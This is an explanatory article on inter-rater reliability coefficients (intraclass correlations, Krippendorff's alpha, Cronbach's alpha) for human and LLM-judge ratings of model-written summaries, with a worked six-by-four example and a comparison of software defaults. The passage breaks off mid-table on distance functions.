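# Inter-rater reliability in evaluating LLM summaries: intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha and Cronbach's alpha

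## Ratings of model-written summaries and the sources of variation in them

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which a set of scores reflects the things scored rather than the people who scored them. Researchers who evaluate a language model's summaries usually have several people score each one and report the reliability as a single coefficient, most often an intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha or Cronbach's alpha. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues had physicians rate clinical summaries for accuracy. The intraclass correlation and Cronbach's alpha were both 0.79, but Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.39.

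Evaluators collect source texts, have one or more models summarise them, and give the summaries to raters with a rubric. The raters score each attribute, such as fluency or accuracy, separately, commonly from 1 to 5. The scores for one attribute form a table with a row for each summary and a column for each rater, and all three coefficients are calculated from this table.

These grids can be large. SummEval, a public benchmark of news summaries, has 1,600 summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of all eight of SummEval's human raters on four attributes, which makes 51,200 scores if no cell is empty (own calculation). The benchmark in *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) has 14,700 scores, from three raters who each scored 14 summaries of the reviews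 of each of 50 products on seven attributes.

Other sets of ratings are small and incomplete. For *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, two raters scored each of 31 call summaries on eight attributes, producing 496 ratings. The raters came from a pool of seven hospital residents, each of whom saw only eight or nine summaries, so most combinations of resident and summary have no ratings.

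### Summary, severity and residual

Take one attribute and one cell. The score in it depends partly on how good the summary is and partly on how strict the rater is. Whatever those two facts fail to predict is the residual. In the notation of ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, lightly adapted, the score of summary *s* by rater *r* is

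$$y_{sr} = \mu + \mu_s + \mu_r + \mu_{sr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\mu_s$ the amount by which this summary stands above or below it, $\mu_r$ the same for the rater, and $\mu_{sr}$ the residual. If the three effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{summary}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$$

The rater term represents differences in severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) defines severe raters as people who consistently give lower scores than others, whatever the quality of the response. The paper estimates severity for 15 trained raters who scored news summaries on seven-point scales. Most were near the middle, three were consistently lenient and three tended to be harsh. Severity matters most when raters see different summaries,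 because two equally good models can get different averages if a harsher rater happens to score one model's summaries.

The residual combines a rater's particular reaction to a particular summary, such as a cardiologist forgiving a clumsy note because it gets the drug doses right, with random error, such as a slip or the effect of tiredness. Separating them requires a second score from the same rater on the same summary, which is easy to get from an LLM judge (a language model used as a rater). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models scoring essays from 0 to 1,000, collected repeated scores and reported a judge-by-essay variance of 3,471 and a variance between repeats of 1,877. About two thirds of what a single round of scoring would have counted as residual was therefore a stable difference in how the judges scored particular essays (own calculation).

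Reliability is the share of variance due to the summaries:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{summary}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Error always includes the residual, but whether it also includes rater severity depends on how the scores will be used. Much of the disagreement between coefficients comes from this choice. For a sense of scale, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriately language learners phrase their replies, gives variances for its human raters of 0.871 between responses, 0.145 between raters (severity) and 0.391 residual. Responses account for 62% of the total variance, severity for 10% and the residual for 28% (own calculation).

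LLM judges can differ in severity far more than trained people do. In the essay audit, differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of all variance. On a public collection of student essays, the two trained human raters of each set differed on average by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' severities spread over 15 to 33% of it. The range across a whole panel tends to exceed the gap between two people, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

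Because reliability is a share of the total variance, it also depends on which summaries are rated. If nearly all of them are equally good, $\sigma^2_{\text{summary}}$ is small, and reliability is low even when the raters are careful.

### Agreement, consistency and internal consistency

David Howell's *Intraclass Correlation* (University of Vermont) describes two hypothetical raters who score the same 15 people, one about five points higher throughout. If they scored summaries this way, they would rank them in the same order. Their consistency (whether they place the summaries in the same relative positions) would be perfect, but their agreement (whether they give the same summary the same score) would be very poor.

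Whether an evaluator needs agreement or only consistency depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose a hospital lets a summary into the patient record only if it scores 4 or more for accuracy. A summary that passes with a lenient rater may fail with a harsh one, so the hospital needs agreement. A researcher who wants to know which of two models writes better summaries, and who has the same raters score everything, can ignore differences in severity because they shift both models' averages by the same amount. Ten Hove and colleagues count severity as error when the score itself matters, but not when only the differences between subjects matter and every rater has scored every subject.

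Some statisticians would not call the second case reliability. J. J. Bartko advised in 1976 that consistency is never the right concept for raters. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) thought this too sweeping in *Intraclass Correlations*, which most later work on the subject builds on. Their counterexample is a study in which one fixed set of judges scores every target and the researcher correlates the judges' average with some other variable. Adding a constant to one judge's scores does not change that correlation, so counting the constant as error would understate how well the scores serve their purpose.

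The reply is sound, but it depends on the same judges rating every summary. In the hospital-call study, where pairs of residents saw different summaries, a harsh resident lowers the scores of only the eight or nine summaries they rated. Severity then also affects the ranking, and even a consistency coefficient counts part of it as error.

Internal consistency, unlike agreement between raters, concerns whether the attributes on a rating instrument, such as fluency, coherence and relevance, rise and fall together from one summary to the next. It can be calculated from a single rater's scores. If each of two raters forms a general impression of a summary and gives it roughly the same mark on every attribute, internal consistency is high for both, even if they like entirely different summaries. Conversely, two raters may agree exactly on accuracy and on brevity, but if the accurate summaries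 are mostly the long ones, the instrument's internal consistency will be poor even though the raters have done nothing wrong.

### Reliability and validity

Raters can also agree on scores that are not valid, meaning that the scores do not measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because scores that are mostly noise cannot track any quality, but high reliability does not guarantee validity. Writing about human labels in general, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that consistent raters are still inaccurate if their judgments miss the construct of interest.

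Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that people who give only an overall preference may mistake fluent summaries for informative ones. They had three crowd annotators per sample score each attribute separately, for human-written summaries and for those of five models. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. Raters who rewarded fluency when judging overall quality could therefore agree closely with one another and still wrongly prefer the model summaries.

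Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to SummEval ratings that separates a summary's quality from the severity of its raters, once for the eight human raters and once for 17 small open-weight LLM judges. The reliability of the resulting quality estimates was 0.859 for the humans and 0.948 for the LLMs, so each panel could tell the summaries apart. However, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37, which indicates that much of what the panels measured differed and that the LLM panel's higher reliability did not necessarily make it the better guide to quality. Dropping the smallest judges raised the correlation to 0.41. Also dropping the five crowd raters, which left only the three expert humans, raised it to 0.69, which suggests that the crowd raters accounted for a large part of the disagreement.

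Evaluators can also raise agreement without improving measurement. The three raters of the opinion-summary benchmark scored everything once, then discussed any ratings two or more points apart until the gap was at most one. Their average agreement score rose from 0.70 to 0.86. This procedure removes large disagreements by design, though it may well have corrected real mistakes too. The usual models of reliability also assume that raters score independently, which was no longer true in the second round. The 0.70 is the better estimate of the agreement three new raters would reach on their own.

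### The six-by-four example

Shrout and Fleiss illustrated their coefficients with a table of scores from four judges on six targets, small enough to work through by hand. Howell reprints the scores in University of Vermont materials. Here, the targets represent summaries and the judges represent raters scoring a single attribute. The averages are this report's own calculations.

| Summary | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
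|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The first two raters show very poor agreement but fairly good consistency. Rater 2 is far more severe. Rater 2's highest score, a 5, is below rater 1's lowest, a 6, and their scores for the same summary differ by four to seven points. But they rank the summaries similarly. Both put summary 5 at the top, summary 2 at or tied for the bottom, and summaries 1 and 3 in the upper half.

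The intraclass correlations and Cronbach's alpha are calculated from four mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that are free to vary. Shrout and Fleiss print only the results, so the intermediate steps here were calculated for this report and rounded only at the end.

Subtracting the overall average, 5.29, from each summary's average gives six differences, whose squares add up to 14.05. Each average represents four ratings, so multiplying by 4 gives a sum of squares of 56.21. The six differences must sum to zero, so only five can vary freely. Dividing by 5 gives the mean square between summaries, BMS = 11.24.

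The rows show how much the scores vary within each summary. Summary 1 has scores of 9, 2, 5 and 8, with an average of 6, so the squared deviations are 9, 16, 1 and 4, which add up to 30. The total over all six rows is 112.75. Each row has three degrees of freedom, which makes 18 in all, so the mean square within summaries is WMS = 112.75 / 18 = 6.26.

That figure combines differences in severity with all other differences between raters on the same summary. To separate them, we can repeat the row calculation for the columns. The squared differences between the four raters' averages and 5.29 add up to 16.24. Multiplying by 6, because each average covers six ratings, gives 97.46, and dividing that by 3 gives the mean square between raters, JMS = 32.49.

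Subtracting the sum of squares for raters (97.46) from the sum of squares within summaries (112.75) leaves a residual of 15.29. The residual has 18 − 3 = 15 degrees of freedom, so its mean square (EMS) is 15.29/15 = 1.02.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between summaries (BMS) | 56.21 | 5 | 11.24 |
| Within summaries (WMS) | 112.75 | 18 | 6.26 |
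| Between raters (JMS) | 97.46 | 3 | 32.49 |
| Residual (EMS) | 15.29 | 15 | 1.02 |

Each rating also has its own residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Rater 4 scores 1.38 points above the overall average and summary 2 averages 3.00, so the predicted rating is about 4.4, but rater 4 gave the summary a 2. This one rating accounts for more than a third of the residual sum of squares. The table doesn't show whether rater 4 saw a flaw that the others missed or made a mistake.

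The two larger mean squares each include some residual variance, so we have to subtract it to estimate the variances in the decomposition above. If the raters are a random sample, BMS estimates four times the summary variance plus the residual variance, and JMS estimates six times the rater variance plus the residual variance. Subtracting EMS from BMS and JMS, then dividing by four and six, gives variances of about 2.56 for the summaries and 5.24 for rater severity, with 1.02 for the residual (own calculation). In this small table, rater severity accounts for about twice as much variance as differences between the summaries.

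## The intraclass correlation and its six forms

An intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how strongly two scores for the same summary correlate. An ordinary correlation relates two different variables, such as height and weight, whereas an ICC relates scores that belong to the same class, so it makes no difference which rater's score comes first. In most designs the ICC equals the share of score variance due to the summaries, so it directly estimates reliability.

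The six-by-four ratings have a variance of about 2.56 between summaries, 5.24 for rater severity and 1.02 for the residual. Which reliability to report also depends on three decisions that Shrout and Fleiss set out: whether the design is one-way or two-way, whether severity counts as error, and whether the evaluator will use single scores or means. These decisions lead to six coefficients, which range from 0.17 to 0.91 on this table.

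### The reliability of one rater's score

In a one-way design, each summary has its own set of *k* raters, picked at random from a larger pool. In a complete two-way design, the same *k* raters score every summary. Nichols (1998), in *Choosing an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*, also uses the one-way model when raters may overlap but nobody can tell who gave which score. A crowdsourcing platform that returns three anonymous scores per summary would produce such data.

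With one-way data, an evaluator cannot tell a severe rater from one who disliked that summary in particular. All variation within a row therefore counts as error, and the formula needs only the mean squares between summaries (BMS) and within them (WMS):

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{BMS - WMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,WMS} = \frac{11.24 - 6.26}{11.24 + 3 \times 6.26} = 0.17$$

The first figure in the label stands for the one-way design and the second for a single rater's score.

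The same four raters scored every summary, so each summary got one score from the harsh rater 2 and one from the lenient rater 1, and differences in severity did not push the summaries' averages apart. The one-way formula still corrects for such an effect when it subtracts WMS from BMS, and puts the variance between summaries at 1.24 instead of 2.56 (own calculation). Its estimate would be fair if 24 different people had supplied the 24 scores, because chance would then have given some summaries harsher raters than others and pushed their averages apart. Shrout and Fleiss warn that using ICC(1,1) on two-way data will, on average, underestimate the reliability.

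The two-way analysis splits the variation within summaries into a part for raters (JMS) and a residual (EMS). With *n* summaries, the coefficient that still counts severity as error is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,EMS + k\,(JMS - EMS)/n} = \frac{10.22}{11.24 + 3.06 + 20.98} = 0.29$$

The last term in the denominator lowers the coefficient when raters differ in severity, and here it is larger than the other two terms combined. Dividing the numerator and denominator by 4 gives the same ratio in terms of variances, 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.24 + 1.02).

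If severity does not matter, that term drops out:

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS + (k-1)\,EMS} = \frac{10.22}{11.24 + 3.06} = 0.71$$

In terms of variances, ICC(3,1) is 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02). ICC(2,1) measures agreement and ICC(3,1) measures consistency, so ICC(3,1) is much higher when raters differ mainly in severity.

Shrout and Fleiss base the choice between ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) on how the evaluator will use later scores. Suppose that after a pilot, each rater scores a separate batch of summaries. If the evaluator pools all the scores, differences in the raters' severity add to the variation, so ICC(2,1) is the right coefficient. If the evaluator analyses each rater's batch separately and then combines the results, severity has no effect and ICC(3,1) is right. To compare two models this way, the evaluator would have each rater score summaries from both, then average the differences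 the raters found between the models. This analysis is more complicated and loses some degrees of freedom, but the evaluator may have little alternative if the two coefficients in the pilot are as far apart as 0.29 and 0.71.

In AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Mixed Factorial Design*, Kilem Gwet uses two small tables to show what a consistency coefficient measures. Each has two raters and six subjects. In the first table, rater 1 scores five points above rater 2 on five subjects and six points above on the other. In the second, the raters are never more than two points apart and their averages are almost equal, but which of them is higher varies from subject to subject. The second pair agrees more closely, but ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 0.17 for the first pair and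 0.72 for the second (all four values are own calculations).

In the second table, agreement is slightly higher than consistency, even though agreement is the stricter standard. IBM, which publishes the statistics program SPSS, explains in a support note that this happens when JMS is smaller than EMS, because the severity term is then negative and makes the denominator smaller. A true variance cannot be negative, so the sensible reading is that the data show no difference in severity. The coefficients can also be negative, when BMS is smaller than the mean square that the formula subtracts from it.

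Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation – A discussion and demonstration of basic features*, recommend calculating all three single-score coefficients instead of choosing a model in advance. If the three are nearly equal, the raters do not differ systematically. If consistency is higher than agreement, they do, and the one-way coefficient is misleading. The values of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 clearly show such a difference. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the three coefficients were identical to one another within each essay topic. On the test data, however, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 depending on the topic, so the absence of systematic differences between raters did not make the scores reliable.

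### The reliability of a mean

The third decision is whether to describe one rater's score or the mean of *k* scores. Each of the three coefficients has a version for means:

$$\text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{BMS - WMS}{BMS} = \frac{4.98}{11.24} = 0.44$$

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS + (JMS - EMS)/n} = \frac{10.22}{11.24 + 5.24} = 0.62$$

$$\text{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{BMS - EMS}{BMS} = \frac{10.22}{11.24} = 0.91$$

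With four raters, these are ICC(1,4), ICC(2,4) and ICC(3,4). Averaging does not change the variance between summaries, but it divides the error variance by the number of raters. For ICC(2,4), the error variance falls from 6.26 to about 1.57, and the ratio becomes 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.57). The error still includes a smaller contribution from rater severity, so the mean of all four raters has a lower reliability for agreement (0.62) than a single rater has for consistency (0.71).

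ICC(3,*k*) is algebraically the same as Cronbach's alpha with raters in place of test items.

The mean is the natural unit if a team always does the scoring, such as a group of physicians who assess patients together. Shrout and Fleiss observe that researchers more often switch to means because single scores are too unreliable. That is legitimate as long as the conclusions are also about means. They describe a 1972 study by Marjorie Bayes in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. Bayes correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the mean of the 30 ratings, which was the variable she analysed, but then applied her findings to single observers. She did not report the reliability of one observer's rating, which was below 0.30. Shrout and Fleiss advise giving both values in such cases.

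With enough raters, almost any set of scores has a reliable mean. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 participants in one group rated six items for accuracy. ICC(2,1) was 0.31 and ICC(3,*k*) was 0.99. Ignoring differences in rater severity raises the coefficient only from 0.31 to 0.39, the ICC(3,1) calculated here from the published mean squares. Averaging over 265 people raises it the rest of the way to 0.99. That figure is correct for the mean rating, but it does not measure whether one participant could replace another.

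### A second set of labels

Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong introduced another notation in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (1996), and much statistical software follows it. They mark two-way coefficients with an A for absolute agreement or a C for consistency. In one of their examples, two raters give three targets the paired scores (2,4), (4,6) and (6,8). The second rater always scores two points higher, so ICC(C,1) is 1.00, but ICC(A,1) is only 0.67.

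| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Design | Severity counts as error | Score | Six-by-four example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | One-way | Yes | Single | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | Two-way | Yes | Single | 0.29 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | Two-way | No | Single | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,*k*) | ICC(*k*) | One-way | Yes | Mean | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,*k*) | ICC(A,*k*) | Two-way | Yes | Mean | 0.62 |
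| ICC(3,*k*) | ICC(C,*k*) | Two-way | No | Mean | 0.91 |

A report that gives only "ICC = 0.87" could mean any of these forms. If 0.87 is ICC(A,1), the raters are close to interchangeable. If it is the reliability of a mean, the reliability of a single rater's score is 0.63 when the mean is over four raters and only 0.40 when it is over ten (own calculation, using the Spearman-Brown formula, which converts between the two reliabilities). If it is a consistency coefficient, the raters may differ by several points on every summary. Without knowing the form and the number of raters, a reader cannot compare the figure with another study's or decide whether one rater would be enough next time.

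Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to state which form of the ICC they used. According to *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), health researchers often give too little detail about their ICCs and seem to misunderstand how to select them. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that researchers who want to defend a rating procedure can look for the coefficient with the most favourable value. They recommend publishing the variances as well as the ICC. A reader can use the three variances from a two-way study to calculate the agreement and consistency coefficients for any number of raters.

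### Software defaults

Many evaluators use their software's default form without noticing, and the defaults differ between programs. R Documentation's *Intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for oneway and twoway models* lists the defaults for the ICC function in the R package irr as one-way, consistency and single. An evaluator who enters a complete table of ratings and keeps these defaults gets ICC(1,1), even though the same raters scored every summary.

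SPSS, by contrast, defaults to a two-way model with fixed raters and consistency. Nichols described these defaults for SPSS users in 1998, and IBM's *RELIABILITY*, the reference page for the current command, still lists both. According to IBM's *ICC Subcommand (RELIABILITY command)*, the program prints a single and an average measure together. Under the default settings, both measures ignore differences in how severely raters score.

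Stata's result depends on how the user writes the command. The manual entry, Stata's *icc*, works through the six-by-four ratings. If the user names only the variable for the summaries, Stata uses a one-way design. If the user also names the raters, it calculates agreement, and adding the option for fixed raters changes this to consistency.

The R package psych avoids the problem by printing all six forms. Its automated tests, in *test ICC*, check the output against Shrout and Fleiss's published values.

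| Software and command | Form calculated by default | Six-by-four example |
|---|---|---|
| irr | ICC(1,1) | 0.17 |
| SPSS | ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) | 0.71 and 0.91 |
| Stata, summaries only | ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*) | 0.17 and 0.44 |
| Stata, summaries and raters | ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,*k*) | 0.29 and 0.62 |
| Stata, with fixed raters | ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) | 0.71 and 0.91 |
| psych | All six | 0.17 to 0.91 |

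Two evaluators with the same ratings could therefore report 0.17 from irr and 0.91 from SPSS, each having accepted the default.

The wording in the programs adds to the confusion. The irr documentation calls its one-way coefficient a measure of consistency, while SPSS and Stata call the same coefficient absolute agreement. "Absolute agreement" is the better name, because the one-way formula counts severity as error. The psych manual page, R Documentation's *Intraclass Correlations (ICC1, ICC2, ICC3 from Shrout and Fleiss)*, wrongly states that ICC2, like ICC3, removes differences between the judges' averages, although the ICC2 formula a few lines earlier includes them. R Documentation's *Intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for oneway and twoway models* explains that the package irrNA exists partly to correct three bugs in version 0.84.1 of irr, one of which produces wrong *p*-values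 for the two agreement coefficients.

It can be unclear which form of the ICC a paper reports. For *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (2024), He, Bhasuran and colleagues asked five medical experts to rate 35 model-written answers to patients' questions about laboratory tests on four attributes. The ICCs were between 0.567 and 0.633, and the researchers concluded that agreement was high. They say they used the default of the R package irr, which they describe as the reliability of an average score under a one-way model, but the default is the reliability of a single score. The published confidence intervals fit the average version, so these are probably values of ICC(1,5). In that case, the reliability of one expert's score was only about 0.21 to 0.26 (own calculations). The one-way model also ignores that the same five experts rated every answer, which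 would tend to make the coefficients too low.

### Fixed and random raters

Raters are random, in the statistical sense, if they represent a larger pool of people who could have done the scoring, and fixed if nobody else's scores are of interest. This is separate from whether severity counts as error, but Shrout and Fleiss combined the two, pairing random raters with agreement in ICC(2,1) and fixed raters with consistency in ICC(3,1). McGraw and Wong added the two missing combinations, each for single scores and for means, which raised the number of forms from six to ten.

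| | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random raters | 0.29, ICC(2,1) | 0.71, no Shrout and Fleiss label |
| Fixed raters | 0.29, no Shrout and Fleiss label | 0.71, ICC(3,1) |

The table gives the single-score values for the six-by-four example. The values differ between columns but not between rows, because the ten forms share six formulas. The rows differ in whether an evaluator can generalise the result to other raters from the same pool, which is possible with random raters but not with fixed ones. In Stata, choosing fixed raters raises the value from 0.29 to 0.71, but only because that option also changes the default from agreement to consistency.

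Both of the added combinations have uses. Suppose several laboratories adopt the same rubric, and each hires its own raters to score all of its summaries. The raters are random because they differ between laboratories, but comparing models within a laboratory requires only consistency.

McGraw and Wong's example for fixed raters and agreement comes from adoption research. The biological mother and the adopted child take the place of two raters, and IQ is the score. The raters are fixed because the two roles are not a sample from a larger set, and agreement is used because the difference between their average IQs matters. Stata's manual reproduces the example with ten pairs. As the children's average IQ goes from 3 to 9 to 15 points above their mothers', consistency stays at 0.71 and agreement falls from 0.72 to 0.62 to 0.49.

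The estimates are the same, but the underlying theory differs. If the raters are fixed, a summary's true score is its average over those raters. If one rater especially likes a summary, the others must then like it relatively less, so that these reactions add up to zero. Two raters' reactions to the same summary are therefore negatively correlated, which lowers the ICC and can even make its true value negative.

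ICC(3,*k*), the version for the mean of a fixed panel's scores, is correct only if raters have no individual preferences among summaries. Suppose the panel includes the cardiologist who forgives clumsy notes. This preference is part of what the panel's mean measures, so only random error should lower the reliability. But with one score per rater and summary, the preference can't be separated from random error. ICC(3,*k*) therefore counts it as error and comes out too low (own inference from Shrout and Fleiss's expected mean squares).

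The dispute over fixed raters grew out of Bartko's 1976 argument that only agreement, and not consistency, should count as reliability. James Algina replied that generalizability theory, a broader framework for measurement error that includes studies of raters as a special case, allows for fixed raters. Bartko repeated his position in 1978 without directly answering him. Shrout and Fleiss sided with Algina, giving the example of a correlational study in which one set of judges does all the ratings. Gwet also defends treating raters as fixed when no others are being considered, as when a laboratory compares an existing measuring instrument with a new one. He recommends first testing whether the raters' scores centre on the same value, and abandoning the fixed-rater coefficient if they do not. He also advises using that coefficient whenever possible because it generally gives a higher value,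 but this is harder to defend. The value is higher because the formula leaves out differences in rater severity, which is a reason to use it only when those differences do no harm.

Ten Hove and colleagues accept consistency ICCs but argue that raters should seldom, if ever, be treated as fixed. They give three reasons. First, the raters in a study are rarely all the people who could have done the job. Second, a fixed-rater coefficient requires every rater to score every subject, and few studies have the time or money for that. Third, an ICC generalises from a sample to a population, so it is unclear what the generalisation means if the raters are the whole population.

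They also reject the usual reasons for calling raters fixed. Some researchers treat raters as fixed because they recruited whoever was available, but a convenience sample is still a sample, and a repeat of the study would probably use other people. Two parents who rate their own child are irreplaceable, but then nobody wants to generalise to other raters, so the question of inter-rater reliability does not arise. They argue that even the justices of the US Supreme Court should count as random, because the court's membership changes and other candidates are available.

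The first step is convincing for most evaluations of summaries, because a hospital that has three physicians test a summarisation tool wants to know what physicians in general would think of its summaries. The second depends on the size of the study. In the benchmark of opinion summaries, for instance, three raters scored all 700 summaries. The third seems too strong, because an evaluator with a fixed panel may still want to generalise to new summaries, and Shrout and Fleiss's example requires only that.

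The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Ten Hove and colleagues would use a consistency coefficient in Shrout and Fleiss's example too, and get the same number, but they would treat the judges as random. They think several methodological articles have confused the two questions, including a 2019 article by William Revelle, who wrote psych, and David Condon.

An LLM judge is a better candidate for a fixed rater than a person is. If a company scores every summary with one version of one model and plans to keep doing so, it has no other rater to consider, as with Gwet's instruments. The comparison with the Supreme Court still applies once the developer withdraws that version, because the company must then choose a replacement, and a coefficient that treated the old judge as fixed gives no information about how the new one will score.

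## Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which trained observers classify or score material such as newspaper articles and broadcasts. Klaus Krippendorff proposed a version for numerical scores in 1970. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), Hayes and Krippendorff recommended it as the standard for the field because it works with any number of observers, with categories or numbers, and with missing scores. Some researchers who test language models as judges prefer it for similar reasons. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used it for scores from 1 to 5 instead of the more common correlation coefficients and Cohen's kappa.

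An ICC divides the variance of the scores into parts, whereas Krippendorff's alpha compares distances between pairs of scores. The two can give nearly the same result for numerical scores. On the six-by-four example, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.15 and ICC(1,1) is 0.17.

### Observed and expected disagreement

The general formula is

$$\text{Krippendorff's alpha} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average distance between two scores for the same summary. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average distance between any two scores in the whole table. If the raters always agree, $D_o$ is zero and alpha is 1. If two scores for the same summary are typically as far apart as any other two scores, alpha is 0. If they are even further apart, alpha is negative, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) attributes to sampling error or systematic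 disagreement.

For numerical scores, the distance between two scores is usually their squared difference. Summary 1 in the six-by-four example has scores of 9, 2, 5 and 8, which form six pairs. Their squared differences are 49, 16, 1, 9, 36 and 9, which average 20. The same calculation for every row gives the following averages (all values for this example were calculated for this report).

| Summary | Scores | Average squared distance |
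|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 2, 5, 8 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 6, 1, 3, 2 | 9.33 |
| 3 | 8, 4, 6, 8 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 7, 1, 2, 6 | 17.33 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 6, 9 | 11.33 |
| 6 | 6, 2, 4, 7 | 9.83 |
| All | | 12.53 |

The observed disagreement is therefore 12.53. For the expected disagreement, we ignore which rater gave each score and which summary it was for, and average the squared distance over all 276 pairs of the 24 scores, which gives 14.69. The squared distance between two raters' scores for the same summary is thus, on average, about 85% of that between any two scores in the table, and Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 12.53/14.69 = 0.15.

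There is a shortcut through the mean squares. The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared distance between its pairs. Half of 12.53 is 6.26, the mean square within summaries (WMS), and half of 14.69 is 7.35, the variance of all 24 scores. Halving both leaves their ratio unchanged, so

$$\text{Krippendorff's alpha} = 1 - \frac{6.26}{7.35} = 0.15$$

Krippendorff sets out the calculation differently, using a coincidence matrix, a table with a row and a column for each possible score. Each cell shows how often its two scores occur together for the same summary. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. A summary with four scores has 12 ordered pairs, each weighted by a third, so it contributes four to the total, one for each score. This weighting gives the same result as a plain average over pairs unless some summaries have more scores than others.

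### What counts as chance

$D_e$ is the disagreement that would occur by chance, meaning if the scores were assigned to the summaries at random. If we wrote the 24 scores on cards, shuffled them and dealt four to each summary, the squared distance between two cards for the same summary would average 14.69 over many deals.

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance disagreement using only the scores that the raters gave. Hayes and Krippendorff insist on this because a coefficient should not depend on how many points the scale offers. If no rater gives any summary a 1, removing that option from the rubric afterwards leaves alpha unchanged.

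Krippendorff gives an example in which two observers label ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six of them, and 14 of their 20 labels are 0. The observers disagree 40% of the time, while two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore only 0.095, barely better than chance agreement, which would give 0. Some statisticians object to correcting so heavily for chance when one label is much more common than the others.

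Cohen's kappa, a widely used coefficient for two raters who assign categories, defines chance differently. It assumes that each rater keeps their own set of labels and only the order is random. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this treats each rater's habits as part of the baseline, so systematic disagreement can inflate the coefficient. In the six-by-four example, if each rater kept their own six scores and we shuffled only the order, the average squared distance between two raters of the same summary would be 16.79 instead of 14.69, because the harsh rater 2 would still be far below the lenient rater 1. The coefficient would rise from 0.15 to 0.25, even though the raters' scores are the same.

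Expected disagreement also depends on which scores are pooled. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reports Krippendorff's alpha between human experts and a language model for 14 items in three categories. It notes that the overall alpha is not an average of the category alphas, because each category has its own expected disagreement.

This can mislead evaluators who pool several attributes. Suppose that the four raters score the six summaries on a second attribute and give every summary exactly five points more than on the first. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.15 for each attribute. If the evaluator stacks the two tables into one with 12 rows, alpha rises to 0.54 (own calculation). The raters agree no better, but the pool now includes many pairs with a high score for one attribute and a low score for the other, which increases the expected disagreement. Calculating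 the coefficient for one attribute at a time, as Krippendorff does, is safer.

### Distance functions

An evaluator can adapt Krippendorff's alpha to different kinds of scores by changing the distance function, which assigns a distance to each pair of scores. In the table below, *a* and *b* are two scores, *a* is the lower one, and $f_g$ is the number of times score *g* occurs in the pool.

| Kind of scores | Squared distance between *a* and *b* |
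|---|---|
| Nominal (categories without an order) | 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ |
| Ordinal (ordered, but with steps of unknown size) | $\left(\sum_{g=a}^{b} f_g - \dfrac{f_a + f_b}{2}\right)^2$ |
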